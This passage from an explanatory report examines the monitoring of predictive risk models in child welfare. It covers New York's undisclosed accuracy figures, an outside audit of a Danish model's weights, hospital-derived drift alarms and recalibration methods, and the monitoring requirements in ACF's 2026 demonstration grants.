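| Cases followed by severe harm | Missing |
| Flagged cases followed by severe harm | Missing |

Suppose severe harm followed in 2,000 of the 50,000 cases, and the model had flagged 400 of those. The positive predictive value would be 400 of 3,000, or 13 percent. Recall would be 400 of 2,000, or 20 percent, compared with 6 percent if the unit had picked cases at random. The false positive rate would be 2,600 of 48,000, or 5.4 percent. If the model flagged only 300 of 2,000 the next year, readers could see that recall had fallen to 15 percent. They could check fairness the same way if the city published all four numbers for each racial group.

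Outcomes take two years to observe, so the March 2026 report could have included these figures for cases scored through 2023. They would have shown how well the old model worked shortly before ACS replaced it. The city has disclosed that drift was serious enough to justify retraining, but not how much accuracy the model had lost, whether the loss was greater for some groups, or whether the new version restored the lost accuracy.

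### A Danish model with nine variables

Researchers at Aarhus University and VIA University College developed Decision Support (*Beslutningsstøtten*), a model inspired by Allegheny's, to help Danish social workers assess reports about children. The municipalities of Silkeborg and Hjørring piloted it on 208 cases between November 2018 and February 2019.

In *Failing Our Youngest*, Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara (2024) audited the pilot version as outsiders. They obtained the model's structure, weights and score thresholds through a freedom of information request, and the project's leader explained some of the training steps by email. They could not get the training data because of privacy rules, and the developers declined to share their code and evaluation results.

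The developers had trained the model on about 120,000 reports from 2014 and 2015. It predicted whether, within six months of a report, the child would be placed outside the home, be the subject of a severe new report, or receive a preventive measure. By law, preventive measures range from practical help for the family to foster care. The auditors could not find out which ones the developers had counted. If they counted the offer of a place in a youth club, the model was partly predicting which children would get ordinary help.

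The formula is a weighted sum. Multiplied out, it gives a newborn with no history a raw score of −0.035, and the model adds the following amounts to that score.

| Fact | Added to the raw score | Equivalent in years of age |
|---|---|---|
| Each year of the child's age | 0.011 | 1 |
| Each earlier report in the past 90 days | 0.044 | 4 |
| The report concerns a crime by the child | 0.060 | 5 |
| Each intervention in the past 180 days | 0.065 | 6 |
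| The report concerns a parent's substance abuse | 0.102 | 9 |
| The report concerns physical or sexual abuse | 0.148 | 13 |

(The ninth and tenth terms, for past placements, together add 0.027 for a placement in the past year.)

Staff saw a score from 1 to 10, with a tenth of the predictions in each band. A raw score above 0.145 became an 8, and one above 0.237 became a 10.

### How much a child's age counted

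Hansen and colleagues entered data for invented children into the formula and changed one fact at a time. A 17-year-old with no reports scored 8. A 12-year-old with one ordinary report, such as one for skipping school, scored 7. A newborn whose parents had been reported for substance abuse scored 6.

The first of these cases could not arise in practice, because staff run the tool only when a report arrives. In the other two, the auditors counted the current report among the child's recent reports, but the live tool probably did not. In one pilot case, a two-year-old reported for suspected neglect received a score of 1, which the formula gives at that age only if the count of recent reports is zero. If the live tool excluded the current report, the newborn would have scored 4, the 12-year-old 5, and a 17-year-old with an ordinary first report 8. The newborn still ranks below both older children,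 so the auditors' main finding holds.

The social worker in the two-year-old's case had rated the risk at 9 and kept that rating after seeing the model's 1.

Age carried so much weight partly because Danish authorities receive more reports about older children and place more of them outside the home. A model can predict these decisions well and still underestimate the danger to infants, who can't tell anyone about abuse. The formula may also have predicted the decisions poorly for the youngest children. In a later paper, the developers note that most removals in Denmark involve teenagers or newborns. A weight that adds the same amount for every year of age can't represent that pattern, and it gives newborns the lowest scores.

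### Weaker points in the audit

Some of the audit's other criticisms are less convincing, partly because the auditors had limited access. The developers standardized the variables before dividing the records into training and test sets, so the test records slightly influenced the training. Hansen and colleagues cite research in which similar flaws changed the AUC by as much as 0.35. An effect of that size is very unlikely here, because an average over 120,000 records hardly changes when 30 percent of them are left out. Dividing the reports at random raises a more serious problem, because a child with several reports can appear in both sets. The auditors could not check for this without the code.

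They also used national statistics to estimate that about 70 percent of the training cases had the outcome. The formula points to about 12 percent, because the constant term in a linear regression with standardized inputs equals the average outcome, and here it is 0.1175. The developers could have prevented this error by releasing the share of training cases that had the outcome.

AUC keeps its meaning as a ranking probability even when one outcome is much more common than the other, though the auditors also object that this imbalance makes it hard to interpret. The developers reported an AUC of 0.75 for an earlier version, and the better objection to that figure is that it does not measure calibration.

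Outsiders can use the formula to make a limited check for drift, even without case records. The model counts recent reports, so a rise in reports per child could raise scores. Danish authorities received 31 percent more reports in 2018 than in 2015, but the number of children reported rose by almost the same proportion, so the average stayed at about 1.7 reports per child. The model's inputs may therefore have been fairly stable. Outsiders would need data on outcomes to tell whether the additional children were in less danger, which would have made the model's predictions too high.

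### The developers' response and the tool's status

The developers' project description, TrygFondens Børneforskningscenter's *Projektbeskrivelse for forskningsprojektet Underretninger i fokus* (2023), states that the pilot took place after staff had finished their ordinary work on each case, so the scores had no real influence on decisions. Still, social workers changed their own risk ratings in 21 percent of cases after seeing the model's. One had given a rating of 4 to a 16-year-old reported for a crime, then raised it to 8 after the model gave a 10.

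The newer version predicts placement within 12 months and ranks children only against others in their age group, so a score of 10 means a child is in the riskiest tenth for that age. Hansen and colleagues wrote that nobody outside the project knew whether the developers had dealt with the age problem, but the project description, which they cite, mentions the correction. Older children are no longer more likely to get a high score, but the same score now means different levels of risk at different ages, much as Oregon's thresholds gave one score different meanings for different racial groups.

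*Predictive risk modeling for child maltreatment detection and enhanced decision-making* (Rosholm, Bodilsen and colleagues, 2024) reports an AUC above 0.87 for its best model in predicting removal within four months. Among reports where the authorities took no action during the four-month investigation period but intervened soon afterward, more than 60 percent had predicted risks in the top fifth. These results come from 2016 and 2017 records, so they are weak evidence of how the model would perform today.

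The tool is not in use. Independent legal experts doubted that testing it on real cases would be lawful, because it draws on a fixed set of facts about every family, whether or not the report justifies looking at them. The law firm that advises the Danish government disagreed. According to TrygFondens Børneforskningscenter's *Notat om ændringer i projekt Underretninger i fokus* (2022), the project team still dropped the live test as a precaution and planned to continue with test cases instead. Rosholm and colleagues confirmed in July 2024 that Danish caseworkers were not using predictive models in their decisions. In *Ethical Plateaus in Danish Child Protection Services*, Ratner and Schrøder studied all four Danish attempts to build such models and found that none had reached full use.

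### What an outside auditor needs

| | New York City | Denmark, pilot version |
|---|---|---|
| The model, or a way to query it | Neither | Full formula |
| Outcomes by year and group | None published | None released |
| Log of versions and thresholds | A yearly note on whether the tool changed | Thresholds for one version |

Anyone who has a model's formula can work out how it scores a newborn, as the Danish audit showed. A list of weights is less helpful for a model with hundreds of variables, and it is easier to let auditors submit invented families and see the scores. In New York, auditors could change only an invented family's community district and measure how much the score changes. Neither method shows whether the predictions are right.

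That requires outcomes broken down by year and group, and a version log to interpret them. If the share of flagged Black families in New York changes in 2026, the cause could be the retraining, the addition of CARES cases or a change in the families themselves.

The Danish auditors recommend constant monitoring and retraining. They are right about monitoring, but retraining on a fixed schedule can introduce new errors, so each new version needs the same tests as the first.

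### Privacy and small numbers

Most of the information an auditor needs would reveal nothing about any family. Nine weights, ten score bands and an AUC contain no personal data. The Danish developers described their algorithm as a static formula with no data in it. Privacy therefore does not explain why they withheld the evaluation results, though it was a good reason to withhold the training records.

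Counts of outcomes are more sensitive when they are small. If a table shows that ACS flagged three families of one ethnic group in a district and later confirmed abuse in all three, a neighbor who knows one of those families could learn that abuse was confirmed there. If the city hides that cell but publishes the total and every other group's count, a reader can work out the missing number by subtraction. To prevent this, the city would have to hide a second cell, merge groups or districts, or combine several years.

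Combining years also makes the estimates more precise, but it can hide a sudden decline in the latest year, so the agency should still examine the annual numbers internally.

Checks that require individual records can take place in a secure setting. The Danish developers worked on a closed server at Statistics Denmark, the national statistics agency, where codes replaced names and identity numbers. An approved auditor could have rerun their evaluation there and taken away only tables of totals.

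Even this extends the use of records that families had little choice about providing, a concern that *Citizens' data afterlives* (Ratner and Thylstrup, 2024) examines in the Danish project. But an agency that already uses those records to score families has a weak case for refusing to let anyone use them to check the scores. In New York, the state comptroller could do the checking. The retrained model identifies cases only by number, but ACS can use those numbers to match scores with outcomes before auditors see the data. The comptroller could then publish the four counts for each group without releasing any records.

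## Hospital monitoring methods applied to a county hotline: alarms and recalibration

Even with yearly counts of flags and outcomes, New York's comptroller would have to decide whether a change in the numbers was large enough to act on. The most developed methods for deciding this come from hospitals, where models predict events such as death or pneumonia after surgery. Hospitals often learn these outcomes within a month, which makes drift much easier to study there than in child welfare.

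Child welfare agencies have adopted few of these hospital methods. Chor and colleagues recommend that agencies monitor drift in performance and in disparities, but an agency also needs an alarm, a preset signal that a measure has changed enough to require review. *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019) describes the clearest example in child welfare, from Douglas County, Colorado, where alarms cover the model's inputs. No agency appears to have published alarms for its model's calibration or racial gaps.

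### A shortfall of 15 removals

Suppose a county receives 1,000 referrals a month, each about one child. The model places 150 of these children in its top band, each with a 40 percent risk of removal within two years. The county therefore expects 60 removals in this band, but only 45 occur. The standard error, which measures how much the count varies by chance, is √(150 × 0.4 × 0.6), or 6. The shortfall of 15 is 2.5 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a shortfall at least that large in fewer than one month in 100.

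Suppose 30 of the 150 children belong to one racial group, and 9 of them are removed instead of the expected 12. Removals have fallen by the same proportion, but the shortfall is only 1.1 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a shortfall at least this large in more than one month out of six. The county would need five times as many cases, or about five months of referrals, for the same proportional shortfall to reach 2.5 standard errors.

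Those months add to the two-year wait for outcomes. If removals begin to fall for children referred in January 2027, the overall shortfall will show at the end of January 2029 and the group's shortfall at the end of May 2029.

The county could detect a change sooner by counting early removals. If half of all removals happen within six months, the county would expect 30 by then, and a fall of a quarter would be about 1.5 standard errors. It would need nearly three months of referrals to get the same signal, but would have it about nine months after the change instead of 25. But early removals may not change in the same way as later ones.

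Siblings reduce the evidence further because they tend to share an outcome. If the 150 children were 75 pairs of siblings, and the outcomes within each pair had a correlation of 0.5, they would provide only as much information as 100 unrelated children. The shortfall of 15 would then be 2.0 standard errors, and the smaller group would need seven or eight months of referrals instead of five. Douglas County's research data has a separate row for each child on a referral, so an analyst who treated the rows as independent would get too many false alarms. The simplest remedy is to pick one child at random from each referral.

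### Control charts and repeated testing

A control chart plots a measure over time and gives an alarm when a point falls outside preset limits. Control charts began in manufacturing, according to *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of methods for detecting and correcting drift. Analysts often set the limits three standard errors above and below the expected value. For the county's top band, those limits are 42 and 78, so a month with 45 removals would not set off an alarm.

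The limits are wide because the county tests repeatedly. If it tested the top band every month at the usual 5 percent level, it would have a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹²), assuming the tests are independent. With separate monthly tests for four racial groups, the chance rises to 91 percent. For the top band alone, a stricter test with a false alarm rate of about 0.4 percent a month would keep the yearly chance at 5 percent, but the count would then have to be almost 2.9 standard errors from its expected value to trigger an alarm.

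Douglas County's developers also had to limit false alarms. For each of the model's 460 inputs, the software tracks a 100-day moving average. It alerts staff if, for 30 days in a row, the average is more than three standard deviations from its level in the research data. The developers tried a threshold of 1.5 standard deviations, but it produced far too many alerts. A separate monthly test looks for sudden changes.

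These settings make the main alarm slow. Suppose a fault empties a field whose lower limit is 20 percent below its normal level. The 100-day average falls by about 1 percent a day, so it crosses the limit after 20 days, and the alert comes 30 days after that. The monthly test might detect the fault sooner, but neither test would detect every fault. Vaithianathan and colleagues point out that if half the people in the data were men and half were women, swapping their codes would badly damage the predictions without changing the average.

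Every quarter, Douglas County also calculates the model's AUC from foster care placements so far and compares it with the AUC for two-year placements in the research data. But a child referred last month has had little time to enter foster care, so the AUC can change because the mix of recent and older referrals has changed. Giving every child the same follow-up period, such as six months, would avoid this.

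The listed tests do not cover calibration or race, although the developers had seen a possible racial difference before launch. Children who had scored above 16 were 3.9 times as likely as other children to have a later fatal or near-fatal incident. For Black children, the ratio was 1.4, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.5 to 3.9. The numbers were too small to establish a difference, but the developers thought the county should be vigilant. Only about 5 percent of the county's children are Black, so the county would probably have to pool data with neighboring counties to learn more.

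### Adding up small shortfalls

A basic control chart judges each month separately, so it can miss a small decline that continues for many months. The cumulative sum (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds the shortfalls together. Each month, the analyst

1. subtracts the observed number of removals from the expected number,
2. subtracts an allowance, usually half the smallest change that the agency wants to detect quickly,
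3. adds the result to the previous month's total, resetting the total to zero if it is negative, and
4. raises an alarm if the total reaches a preset limit.

In symbols, if *E* is the expected number, *O* the observed number and *K* the allowance, the total for month *t* is

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *E*ₜ − *O*ₜ − *K*)

If the county wants to detect a fall from 60 to 52 removals a month, the allowance is 4. With an alarm limit of 15, a false alarm would occur about once every ten years.

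| Month | Expected | Observed | Shortfall minus 4 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 58 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 60 | 62 | −6 | 0 |
| 3 | 60 | 53 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 60 | 50 | 6 | 9 |
| 5 | 60 | 57 | −1 | 8 |
| 6 | 60 | 51 | 5 | 13 |
| 7 | 60 | 52 | 4 | 17 (alarm) |

A control chart that gave an alarm at 45 removals or fewer would have about the same false alarm rate as the CUSUM, but none of these months would set it off. If the underlying average fell to 52 removals a month, the CUSUM would take about four months on average to detect the change, and the control chart would take between seven and eight. If it fell to 45, both would take about two months. The county would need another CUSUM to detect an excess of removals.

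Real referrals carry different risks, and the mix varies from month to month. In 2000, Steiner and colleagues adapted the CUSUM to surgery by adjusting for each patient's predicted risk. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) develops a more general version for calibration. For each case, the chart compares two hypotheses, that the prediction is right and that the true odds are a set multiple of the predicted odds, such as half. It calculates the probability of the actual outcome under each hypothesis and adds the logarithm of their ratio to a running total.

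For example, halving the odds lowers a 40 percent risk to 25 percent. If a child with a 40 percent predicted risk stays home, the chart adds ln(0.75/0.60), or 0.22. If the child is removed, it adds ln(0.25/0.40), or −0.47. When a child with a 5 percent predicted risk stays home, the chart adds only 0.03, because that outcome is likely whether or not the odds have halved.

To set the alarm limit, the software simulates thousands of sets of outcomes that match the predictions. It then finds the total exceeded by only a small share of the simulations, such as 0.5 percent. It repeats this at each time point, so the false alarm rate stays the same when the number or mix of cases changes.

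In Franck and colleagues' simulations, the chart ran for an average of 205 to 234 time points before a false alarm when the predictions were well calibrated. When they were poorly calibrated, it gave an alarm after an average of 14 to 43 time points. The simulated predictions were spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. Most children reported to a hotline have low predicted risks, so a county would probably need more cases to detect poor calibration. The chart uses only predictions and outcomes, so an agency could apply it to a vendor's model without seeing the code, as long as the scores are probabilities. The chart also assumes that cases are independent, but siblings' cases are related.

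### When treatment changes the outcome

Doctors, like hotline staff, act on predictions. If treatment prompted by a high-risk prediction works, the model can appear to have overestimated the risk. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes this problem.

Monitoring only untreated patients avoids that problem, but their outcome rate depends on which patients doctors treat. Suppose 100 patients have a 40 percent risk without treatment and another 100 have a 10 percent risk. If doctors treat half of the high-risk patients, 30 of the 150 untreated patients, or 20 percent, will have the outcome. If doctors come to trust the model and treat 90 of the high-risk patients, the rate will fall to 14 of 110, or about 13 percent. The model is just as accurate as before, but an alarm based on the overall rate could go off.

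Feng, Gossmann and colleagues propose a way around this in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) and *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (2024). They compare outcomes over time among untreated patients with the same predicted risk. In the example, the outcome rates in these groups stay at 40 and 10 percent however many patients doctors treat. For a model that gives only a yes-or-no flag, the researchers track the positive predictive value and the share of unflagged patients who do not have the outcome. They can also compare patients who share other characteristics that affect treatment. If those include race, the same chart can show whether calibration is changing for one racial group.

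The method works if either of two assumptions holds. The first is that, among patients with the same predicted risk and recorded characteristics, doctors' choice of whom to treat is unrelated to what would happen without treatment. Under the second, doctors may act on unrecorded information, but the resulting difference between untreated patients and all patients must stay constant over time.

Giving more weight to untreated patients who resemble treated ones, as the doubly robust estimator does, works less well here. Doctors' trust in a model changes, and if they treat nearly every high-risk patient, the few left untreated get very large weights. In the 2024 simulations, a CUSUM with these weights never detected the drift when trust was high, even though Feng and colleagues gave it the true probabilities of treatment.

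The researchers limit the chance of any false alarm over the whole monitoring period and divide that chance among the time points. In most of the simulations, the limit was 10 percent. For a logistic regression model that they kept retraining on stable data, the 2022 paper reports an alarm rate of about 10 percent when they looked for changes in the risk itself. The rate was 16 percent when they looked for changes in its log-odds (the logarithm of the odds). For boosted trees, a more flexible kind of model, the rates were 19 and 24 percent. In the 2024 version of this test, no rate exceeded 20 percent. Some of the extra alarms were justified, because the retrained trees were not perfectly calibrated.

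The 2022 simulations also produced too many false alarms when the baseline period contained too few patients, which would be a problem for small groups in a county. With 30 top-band children a month, it takes nearly seven months to collect even 200 cases.

High trust in the model also delayed Feng and colleagues' own alarms when the drift was greatest among high-risk patients, because few of those patients went untreated. Trust made little difference when low-risk patients' risks changed as much as high-risk patients' did.

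The researchers also tried the method on a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. They trained it on patients from January 2018 to May 2019 and began monitoring it in December 2019. The alarm came in late 2020. By then, the hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and the virus had affected patients' health. The alarm could not show which of these changes had triggered it. The model was also poor at ranking patients by risk. A version that they kept retraining stayed calibrated, but its AUC rose only from 0.54 to 0.59.

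A county whose model predicts removal would have to reverse the method, because the county observes removals mainly among families it investigates. It could track the observed-to-expected ratio among investigated families with the same score and the same risk rating from the screener. If the county adopted a new screening default, the families it investigated at each score would change, and the selection bias might change too, so the county should then start a new baseline. A model that predicts another referral after a screen-out can be monitored only among screened-out families, and if staff investigate nearly every high-scoring family, hardly any high-scoring families are left to monitor.

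### Fairness drift in 1.7 million operations

*Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies on how fairness changes over time. It covers 1,739,666 operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. The researchers trained models on operations from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, then measured each model's performance by race and sex every quarter from 2014 to 2023. They applied the models to past records, so the predictions could not have affected anyone's care.

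They tested each model both without updates and with automatic recalibration whenever an alarm showed that its calibration had worsened. The alarms led to two recalibrations of the mortality model, six of the readmission model and four of the pneumonia model. The alarms and the recalibrations used data for all patients together.

Without updates, the pneumonia model's false positive rate rose for both Black and White patients, but faster for Black patients. Recalibration improved the model's performance for both groups but did not close the gap between them. The gap in false positive rates between men and women widened in all three models. Recalibration returned this gap to about its original size in the readmission model, reduced the increase in the mortality model, and made no difference in the pneumonia model.

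The gap in calibration between two groups can narrow because the model gets worse for one of them, as happened with the pneumonia model. Without updates, its calibration worsened for men and stayed about the same for women. Recalibration helped men more than women but left a wider gap than doing nothing, so an agency that looked only at the gap would have preferred the model with worse predictions.

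Even this study was too small for some comparisons. Only 9 percent of the operations were on women, so the estimates for them were imprecise. Davis and colleagues compared only Black and White patients because each quarter included too few patients from other racial groups. A single county will have far fewer cases, so it will be unable to make even more of these comparisons reliably.

Newer work applies CUSUM alarms directly to fairness gaps. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) corrected 21 models for fairness and monitored them as simulated drift set in. Nine set off alarms almost immediately because the correction had never brought the gap below the limit. Five set off alarms seven or eight steps after the drift began, and seven never did. The researchers chose the size of each simulated change, so these numbers do not show how often an agency would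 miss a real one. An early alarm can mean that a correction never worked, so an agency that had corrected its scores as Oregon did would need to rule that out before blaming drift.

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, ran a similar test on simulated patients across 16 diseases. False alarms and missed changes depended much more on the random sample of patients than on the disease. An alarm limit tuned on one sample did not work reliably on another, so a county should not copy its limits from a neighboring county. Roy and colleagues call this part of their work an initial probe.

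### From repairing data to suspending the model

An alarm does not show what caused it. Franck and colleagues note that an agency could simply recalibrate on recent data, but they think it is probably better to ask people who know the field what has changed. The responses below are ordered from the smallest change to the largest.

| What the review finds | Response | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
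| A field is blank or recorded differently | Repair the data | Corrects the affected children's scores |
| Predictions are too high, or too low, at every level of risk | Recalibrate the intercept | Changes probabilities but not ranks |
| High predictions are too high and low ones too low, or the reverse | Recalibrate the slope | Changes probabilities but not ranks |
| The model ranks children less well | Refit | Changes weights, ranks and flags |
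| No version is good enough, or the agency cannot tell | Suspend | Staff decide without a score |

The agency should repair a broken field before recalibrating, because recalibrating around it builds the fault into the predictions, which will then be wrong again when someone fixes the field. The agency should also check whether it has changed which families it investigates, since selective labels can make an unchanged model look worse.

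The intercept in a logistic regression is a constant added to every child's log-odds. To recalibrate it, an analyst keeps the other weights fixed and estimates one number to add to every prediction's log-odds. *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence*, a study of stroke patients, calls this "recalibration in the large".

In the county's top band, the predicted risk was 40 percent, but only 30 percent of the children were removed. The required change is

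ln(0.30/0.70) − ln(0.40/0.60) = −0.85 + 0.41 = −0.44

If the same change in log-odds fits the other bands, a child with a predicted risk of 20 percent (log-odds of −1.39) now has a risk of 13.8 percent (log-odds of −1.83). The analyst should estimate the change from all the bands together, because a shortfall only in the top band would need a different correction.

Recalibration does not change how children are ranked, so the AUC stays the same. If the county moves every cut-off to match, such as from 40 to 30 percent for a score of 20, staff will see no difference unless the screen also shows the predicted risk, as Douglas County's does. If the county leaves the cut-off at 40 percent, only children whose old predicted risk was about 51 percent or more will still score 20, and fewer families will be flagged. In the veterans' study, readmissions became less common and the researchers kept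 a fixed risk threshold. Recalibration reduced the readmission model's recall to below its starting level, probably for a similar reason.

Suppose a model predicts a 50 percent risk of removal for one group of children and a 10 percent risk for another, but 40 percent of the first group and 15 percent of the second are removed. Adding one number to the log-odds can't correct both errors, because the first prediction is too high and the second is too low. The analyst can instead change the slope as well as the intercept, multiplying every prediction's log-odds by 0.6 and then subtracting 0.41. This pulls the predictions closer together and, like changing the intercept alone, keeps the children in the same order of risk.

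An agency can use a closed testing procedure to decide whether to refit its model. The procedure, which *Update and, internal and temporal-validation of the FRANCE-2 and ACC-TAVI* explains for two heart valve models, compares no update, a new intercept, a new intercept and slope, and new weights. It selects new weights only if there is enough evidence that they differ from the old ones.

Recalibration often achieves most of the improvement that refitting would. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* measured a pregnancy model's Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between predictions and outcomes, so lower is better. A new intercept lowered the score from 0.172 to 0.165, adding a new slope lowered it to 0.158, and refitting the model lowered it to 0.157. The closed testing procedure still favored refitting, so a statistically justified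 update can have little practical benefit. A county would have to weigh a gain that small against the work of retraining staff and testing a model that ranks families differently.

**Suspending.** If a fault affects many families, an agency can suspend the model while it looks for the cause, rather than leaving suspension until last. Davis and colleagues mention a sepsis model that was temporarily shut down because its alerts rose by 43 percent early in the pandemic. The agency also needs to know what staff will do without the model. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends verifying the fallback before release, because disabling an AI system that blocks unsafe outputs or routes urgent cases may remove a safeguard. In Allegheny, the fallback would be staff judgment without a score, and the racial gap in screening was wider before the tool was introduced than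 afterward.

Deciding when a fairness problem alone justifies suspension is harder. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* leaves this question to researchers and policymakers. A county could at least set its own limit in advance, so that it isn't choosing one under pressure to defend the tool. For example, it could decide to suspend the tool if one group's false positive rate stays at twice its launch level for a full year.

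### Scheduled updates and alarm-triggered updates

An agency can update its model on fixed dates or only after an alarm. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that every updating method it tested was better than leaving the model alone. Recalibration did at least as well as refitting, which often needed much more data. That favors recalibration for a county, especially one that must wait two years for each outcome.

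Alarms lead to fewer updates than a fixed schedule does. The veterans' models needed two to six updates in ten years, while a six-month schedule, which the American College of Surgeons uses to retrain a related model for comparing hospitals, would have produced 20. Each unnecessary update takes staff time and can introduce new errors. But a decline that affects only a small group may never set off an alarm, whereas a scheduled review ensures that someone looks at that group's results.

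A county could therefore schedule a yearly review of the model, overall and by race, instead of scheduling updates. It could decide after each review to leave the model unchanged, and alarms would prompt extra reviews in between. *Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management*, a January 2026 review article about kidney disease, recommends a similar sequence after an alarm, adjusting the intercept and slope first and retraining the model only if needed.

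The two-year wait makes automatic updates risky. Suppose removals fall sharply in 2027 because courts are closed for several months, then return to normal. The alarm will come in 2029, and a county that recalibrates in response will lower its predictions for new families because of closures that have already ended. Before updating, the county should check whether early removals among more recent referrals have also fallen.

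Frequent retraining can also delay alarms. In Feng and colleagues' 2022 simulations, a large change took a median of 80 more observations to detect when the model kept retraining. After a small change, retraining often corrected the model before an alarm occurred, and fewer than half of the simulations produced one. This is useful if the agency cares only about calibration, but it can hide a change in the agency's decisions, such as a rise in removals, that managers ought to investigate. The county should therefore keep running a fixed copy of the original model and monitor it too.

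### Refitting on the model's own effects

Refitting can reinforce an error if the old model influenced the new data. Suppose investigators would find grounds for removal in 20 percent of families in each of two neighborhoods, A and B, but the model wrongly gives families in A higher scores. The county investigates 80 percent of referrals from A and 40 percent from B, so its records show removals in 16 percent of referrals from A and 8 percent from B. A refitted model that counts uninvestigated families as having no removal will estimate twice as much risk for families in A. If the county then investigates every referral from A and 30 percent of those from B, the next records will show removals in 20 percent of referrals from A and 6 percent from B. The error grows with each refit, even though the records appear to support the model's scores.

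*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* describes the same loop in predictive policing, where retraining on recorded crimes can keep sending police to the same neighborhoods regardless of true crime rates. The county in this example can prevent the loop by training only on investigated families, since the removal rate among them is 20 percent in both neighborhoods. That does not help if the scores also affect removals, as they appear to have done in Northampton County.

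Good test results do not rule this problem out. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can remain accurate after deployment even though its use harms people. It also shows that a drop in AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks people, can be a sign that using the model helps. A lower AUC alone is therefore not enough reason to refit. The safest data for refitting and testing come from families whose scores staff could not see, such as those in the Los Angeles offices not yet using the flags. A county without such offices could hide the scores for a random tenth of referrals and use the data from those.

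Each update also needs its own fairness test, even if it only changes the intercept. Suppose the 150 children in the top band come from two groups of 75, and removals have fallen in only one group. Lowering the intercept would reduce the predicted risk for both.

| | Removals observed | Expected before update | Ratio before | Expected after update | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 22.5 | 1.33 |
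| Group B | 15 | 30 | 0.50 | 22.5 | 0.67 |
| All | 45 | 60 | 0.75 | 45 | 1.00 |

The update brings the overall observed-to-expected ratio to 1. But the predictions for group A, which were correct before, are now too low, and those for group B are still too high. The overall alarm would stop even though both groups' predictions were wrong. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a method for finding the subgroups in which performance has declined most, so that an agency can correct their predictions without much effect on others.

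Before releasing an update, the county should run the old and new versions on the same recent referrals and compare each group's calibration, positive predictive value, recall and false positive rate. With 30 top-band children a month, a year of referrals gives a margin of error of about five percentage points for a group's positive predictive value. Recall will be less precise if few children in the group are removed, since it depends only on those children. If the new version is worse for one group, the county can recalibrate the groups separately, though this changes how children in different groups rank against each other. Or it can keep the old version and tell staff that its predictions are too high for group B.

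## The 2026 federal grants: what a monitoring plan must contain

Ten agencies now have to decide who will do this kind of monitoring and how often. In August 2026, ACF awarded $6 million for predictive analytics pilots to Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. Each gets roughly $600,000 for a three-year project starting September 30, 2026, according to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*. Some will use models to sort hotline calls, and others will work on foster care placements, finding children permanent homes or reducing paperwork.

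The Children's Bureau, part of ACF, set the conditions in a funding notice, *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026). Only state, territorial and tribal agencies could apply, which ruled out counties that already run models, such as Allegheny and Los Angeles. Most experience with these models is therefore in places the grants do not cover, though Oklahoma once piloted the Eckerd program that Illinois dropped.

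The grants follow the issue brief that ACF published on March 5, 2026, after a roundtable in December 2025. ACF (2026) dated both the brief and the roundtable a year earlier in its announcement of the competition, apparently by mistake.

### What the notice requires

Every grantee must monitor its model continuously. Applicants had to describe their tests and metrics, how they would set and review risk thresholds, and when staff could override the model. They also had to explain how they would recalibrate it by "re-examining the relative weights of the variables in the model".

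Statisticians usually call relearning the weights "refitting" rather than "recalibration." An agency that took the wording literally might refit its model when adjusting the intercept would have been enough, so a plan should cover both and specify when the agency would use each.

Grantees must share lessons with other agencies and involve families in oversight, and they send ACF a performance report every six months. The Children's Bureau set no minimum for AUC, calibration or any other measure of accuracy, and the notice does not require grantees to compare errors between racial groups. Grantees also do not have to publish the model or the results of monitoring, so an agency could meet the requirements without telling the public how often its flags are wrong.

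A single accuracy target would have made little sense, because matching children with foster carers is a different task from screening hotline calls. But the bureau could have asked each applicant to choose a measure and state the level at which the agency would stop using the model. It may still be able to ask, since it reviews and approves each project's planning stages before implementation begins.

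Monitoring also carried little weight in the competition. Reviewers scored applications out of 120 points. One scoring item covered recalibration, thresholds and the model's place in everyday practice. It was one of 12 items that together earned up to 25 points, so it was worth about two points if the items counted equally. By comparison, an applicant could earn ten bonus points for joining, or promising to join, A Home for Every Child, ACF's campaign for more foster homes. All 50 states have since joined, so the bonus probably did not separate many applicants.

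Three years is also a short time to check a model that predicts removal within two years. If a grantee launches its model on September 30, 2027, a year into the project, the first children scored will complete their two-year follow-up just as the grant ends. If it launches later, no child will complete the follow-up during the grant. With the September 2027 launch, counting removals within six months instead would give the agency complete follow-up for about 18 months of referrals. Grantees had to plan how to sustain the key elements of their projects after the federal money runs out, but the notice does not list monitoring as one of those elements.

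### Error rates by race and the ban on diversity spending

Grantees may not, "to the extent permitted by law", spend the award on diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility activities. The ban covers related research, activities that discriminate by race or another protected trait, and efforts to promote a "discriminatory equity ideology". The notice does not specify whether comparing a model's false positive rates for Black and White families counts as banned research.

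Other passages in the notice suggest that it might not. Applicants had to describe their experience with "bias mitigation" in predictive analytics, and reviewers gave points for experience with "ethical and equity considerations". In its March brief, ACF listed smaller disparities as a possible benefit of the models. But it is still unclear what a grantee may charge to the award. An agency could argue that error rates by race test accuracy and that it needs them to show that its model does not discriminate, but a federal auditor could reply that the same analysis is equity research.

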